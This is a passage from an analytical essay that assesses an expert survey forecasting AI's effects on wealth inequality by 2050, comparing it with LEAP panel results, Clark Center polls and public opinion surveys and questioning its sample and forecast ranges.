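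This conflicts with Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics. Both could be right about different people. Few respondents expected anything like the 30% yearly growth that some technologists discuss, and including more people who do might make beliefs about AI account for more of the disagreement. The rapid case also covers everything from AI that narrowly beats humans at most tasks to AI that vastly exceeds them, so two economists who imagined different AI would appear to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar AI.

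The explanations for the wealth forecasts mostly mentioned income moving from labour to capital, past trends, taxes and redistribution, and who would own the AI. Central Banking's *Unclear whether AI will reduce or heighten inequality* similarly reports Barr's view that market structure and policy will determine the outcome.

The survey asked how six policies would affect growth and labour force participation, but not how policy would change inequality. Among economists, 72% supported retraining, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Among the public, 48% supported a universal basic income and 57% a job guarantee. None of the six policies would have given people shares in companies, the policy that matters most for the wealth share in many economic models.

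### Whether the sample was good enough

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. They invited every living winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, along with other eminent economists, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from that group. The participants were younger and less cited than the people invited, and 35% worked in North America, compared with 55% of those invited. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups made little difference to the results.

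However, weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may take the technology more seriously than their colleagues, or may have more time because they are less in demand.

The best check comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, and people in AI companies and policy every month. Its February 2026 survey included a shorter version of the questionnaire. The 54 economists who answered gave the same medians for wealth in 2050, 75% overall and 80% with rapid progress. The 51 computer scientists gave higher figures, 76% and 84.7%. They know more about AI than economists do but less about who owns shares, so it isn't clear which group to believe.

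The agreement between the two groups of economists makes it less likely that the result depends on who happened to reply. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, because both groups answered similar questions. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have anchored on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

The eminent economists missing from the survey appear in polls by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago. One poll asked whether AI was likely to have "a measurable impact in increasing income inequality" over ten years. Daron Acemoglu thought the burden would fall mostly on less educated, lower-paid workers. Autor thought AI was "slightly more likely to do the opposite", and Judith Chevalier thought it plausible that inequality would fall. William Nordhaus thought people were exaggerating AI's effects on the whole economy over the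 next decade.

These comments show more disagreement about direction than the medians in Karger and colleagues' survey do. This may be partly because the Clark Center asked about income, which AI could make more equal by helping weaker workers, while the survey's main question was about wealth. The poll question is also harder to score, because "measurable" could mean a tenth of a point on the Gini coefficient or ten points.

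### Other panels and polls

Economists in other surveys are also optimistic about growth but less sure who will share in it. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes an October 2026 Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% of whom expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment. According to the article, gaps between countries and between firms could still widen because large firms and countries with good infrastructure adopt AI sooner.

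In June and July 2026, LEAP's forecasters estimated the growth gap between advanced and developing economies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year recently. The median forecast for developing economies is about 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025.

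Rich and poor countries both grow faster in this forecast, but poor countries catch up more slowly. If developing economies grow at 4.4% a year and advanced economies at 2%, developing economies' output relative to advanced economies' doubles in about 30 years. At 6% and 5%, doubling takes about 73 years. Some respondents thought robots would bring factories back to rich countries and so remove the usual way for poor countries to develop. Trammell and Patel make the same argument, but in their version poor countries stop catching up altogether.

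The same panel estimated that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 a month to give up AI. Respondents noted that a minority of heavy users pulls this average up, so the benefits of using AI may be quite unequal too.

The public is more pessimistic in opinion polls than in numerical forecasts. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic. In Karger and colleagues' survey, members of the public gave nearly the same wealth forecasts as the economists. These respondents had spent time with the historical data, while people answering a short poll had only general impressions.

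Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* describes a poll in which four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. This is useful evidence about who feels able to benefit. But people can judge their own jobs better than the future distribution of wealth, and the poll's sponsor, Groundwork Collaborative, is a liberal campaign group.

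Petitions are even weaker evidence of how likely people think a disaster is. In July 2026, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Someone could reasonably sign because they think a disaster is likely, or because they think it has a 5% chance and would be very harmful.

### Forecasting as far ahead as 2050

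Nobody in the survey has a track record on questions like these. Superforecasters earned that title mostly on questions settled within about a year, such as whether a leader would leave office. Doing well on such short-term questions involves following the news and updating often, which helps much less with a forecast that can't be scored for 24 years. The 2030 forecasts can be checked sooner, but they will test only whether people understood the first few years.

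Economists' ranges for future wealth inequality are probably too narrow, because large changes in the past have come from events that few people would have forecast. The top tenth's share of wealth fell by about 17 percentage points between 1939 and 1985, after a world war, very high taxes and the growth of unions. At that pace it would fall by about 10 points between 2023 and 2050, to roughly 61%. The typical economist's 80% range for 2050 runs from 69% to 80%, so a fall of that size would be well outside it, and a rise of the same size would also be outside it.

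The survey's measure would also stay the same if wealth moved from the rest of the top tenth to the richest few. The survey had no question about the top 1% or the top 0.1%, so a forecast of 75% is compatible with the trillionaires of AI 2027.

### Whether 14% still fits

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability on average, and the median economist gave it 10%. In LEAP's February round, the median economist gave it 20%. Different people answered, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but the timing suggests that newer AI models contributed to the increase.

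At least one forecast of AI's abilities has since looked too cautious. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

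AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, which is roughly the level described in the slow case for 2030. So the slow case looks much less likely than the 38.6% the economists gave it, and the 14% they gave the rapid case looks too low for the parts that involve thinking. But the rapid case also requires robots that can work in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people. Someone could sensibly expect AI to outperform nearly all office workers by 2030 and still choose the moderate case because they doubt such robots will exist by then.

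Correcting the 14% probability of rapid progress would change the forecast of inequality little. The economists' figures imply a top 10% share of about 74% without rapid progress and 80% with it. Weighting these by probability gives a forecast of 75% at the economists' 14%, nearly 76% at 30%, and 77% at 50%. LEAP's economists, who thought rapid progress twice as likely, also forecast 75%.

A much larger change would require economists to revise their views of how very capable AI affects the economy, and they have so far shown little sign of doing so. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of LEAP's experts who thought AI would most likely become the "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. But the median expert's forecast of growth in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 5% for the United States in February 2026 and 5% for all advanced economies that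 summer.
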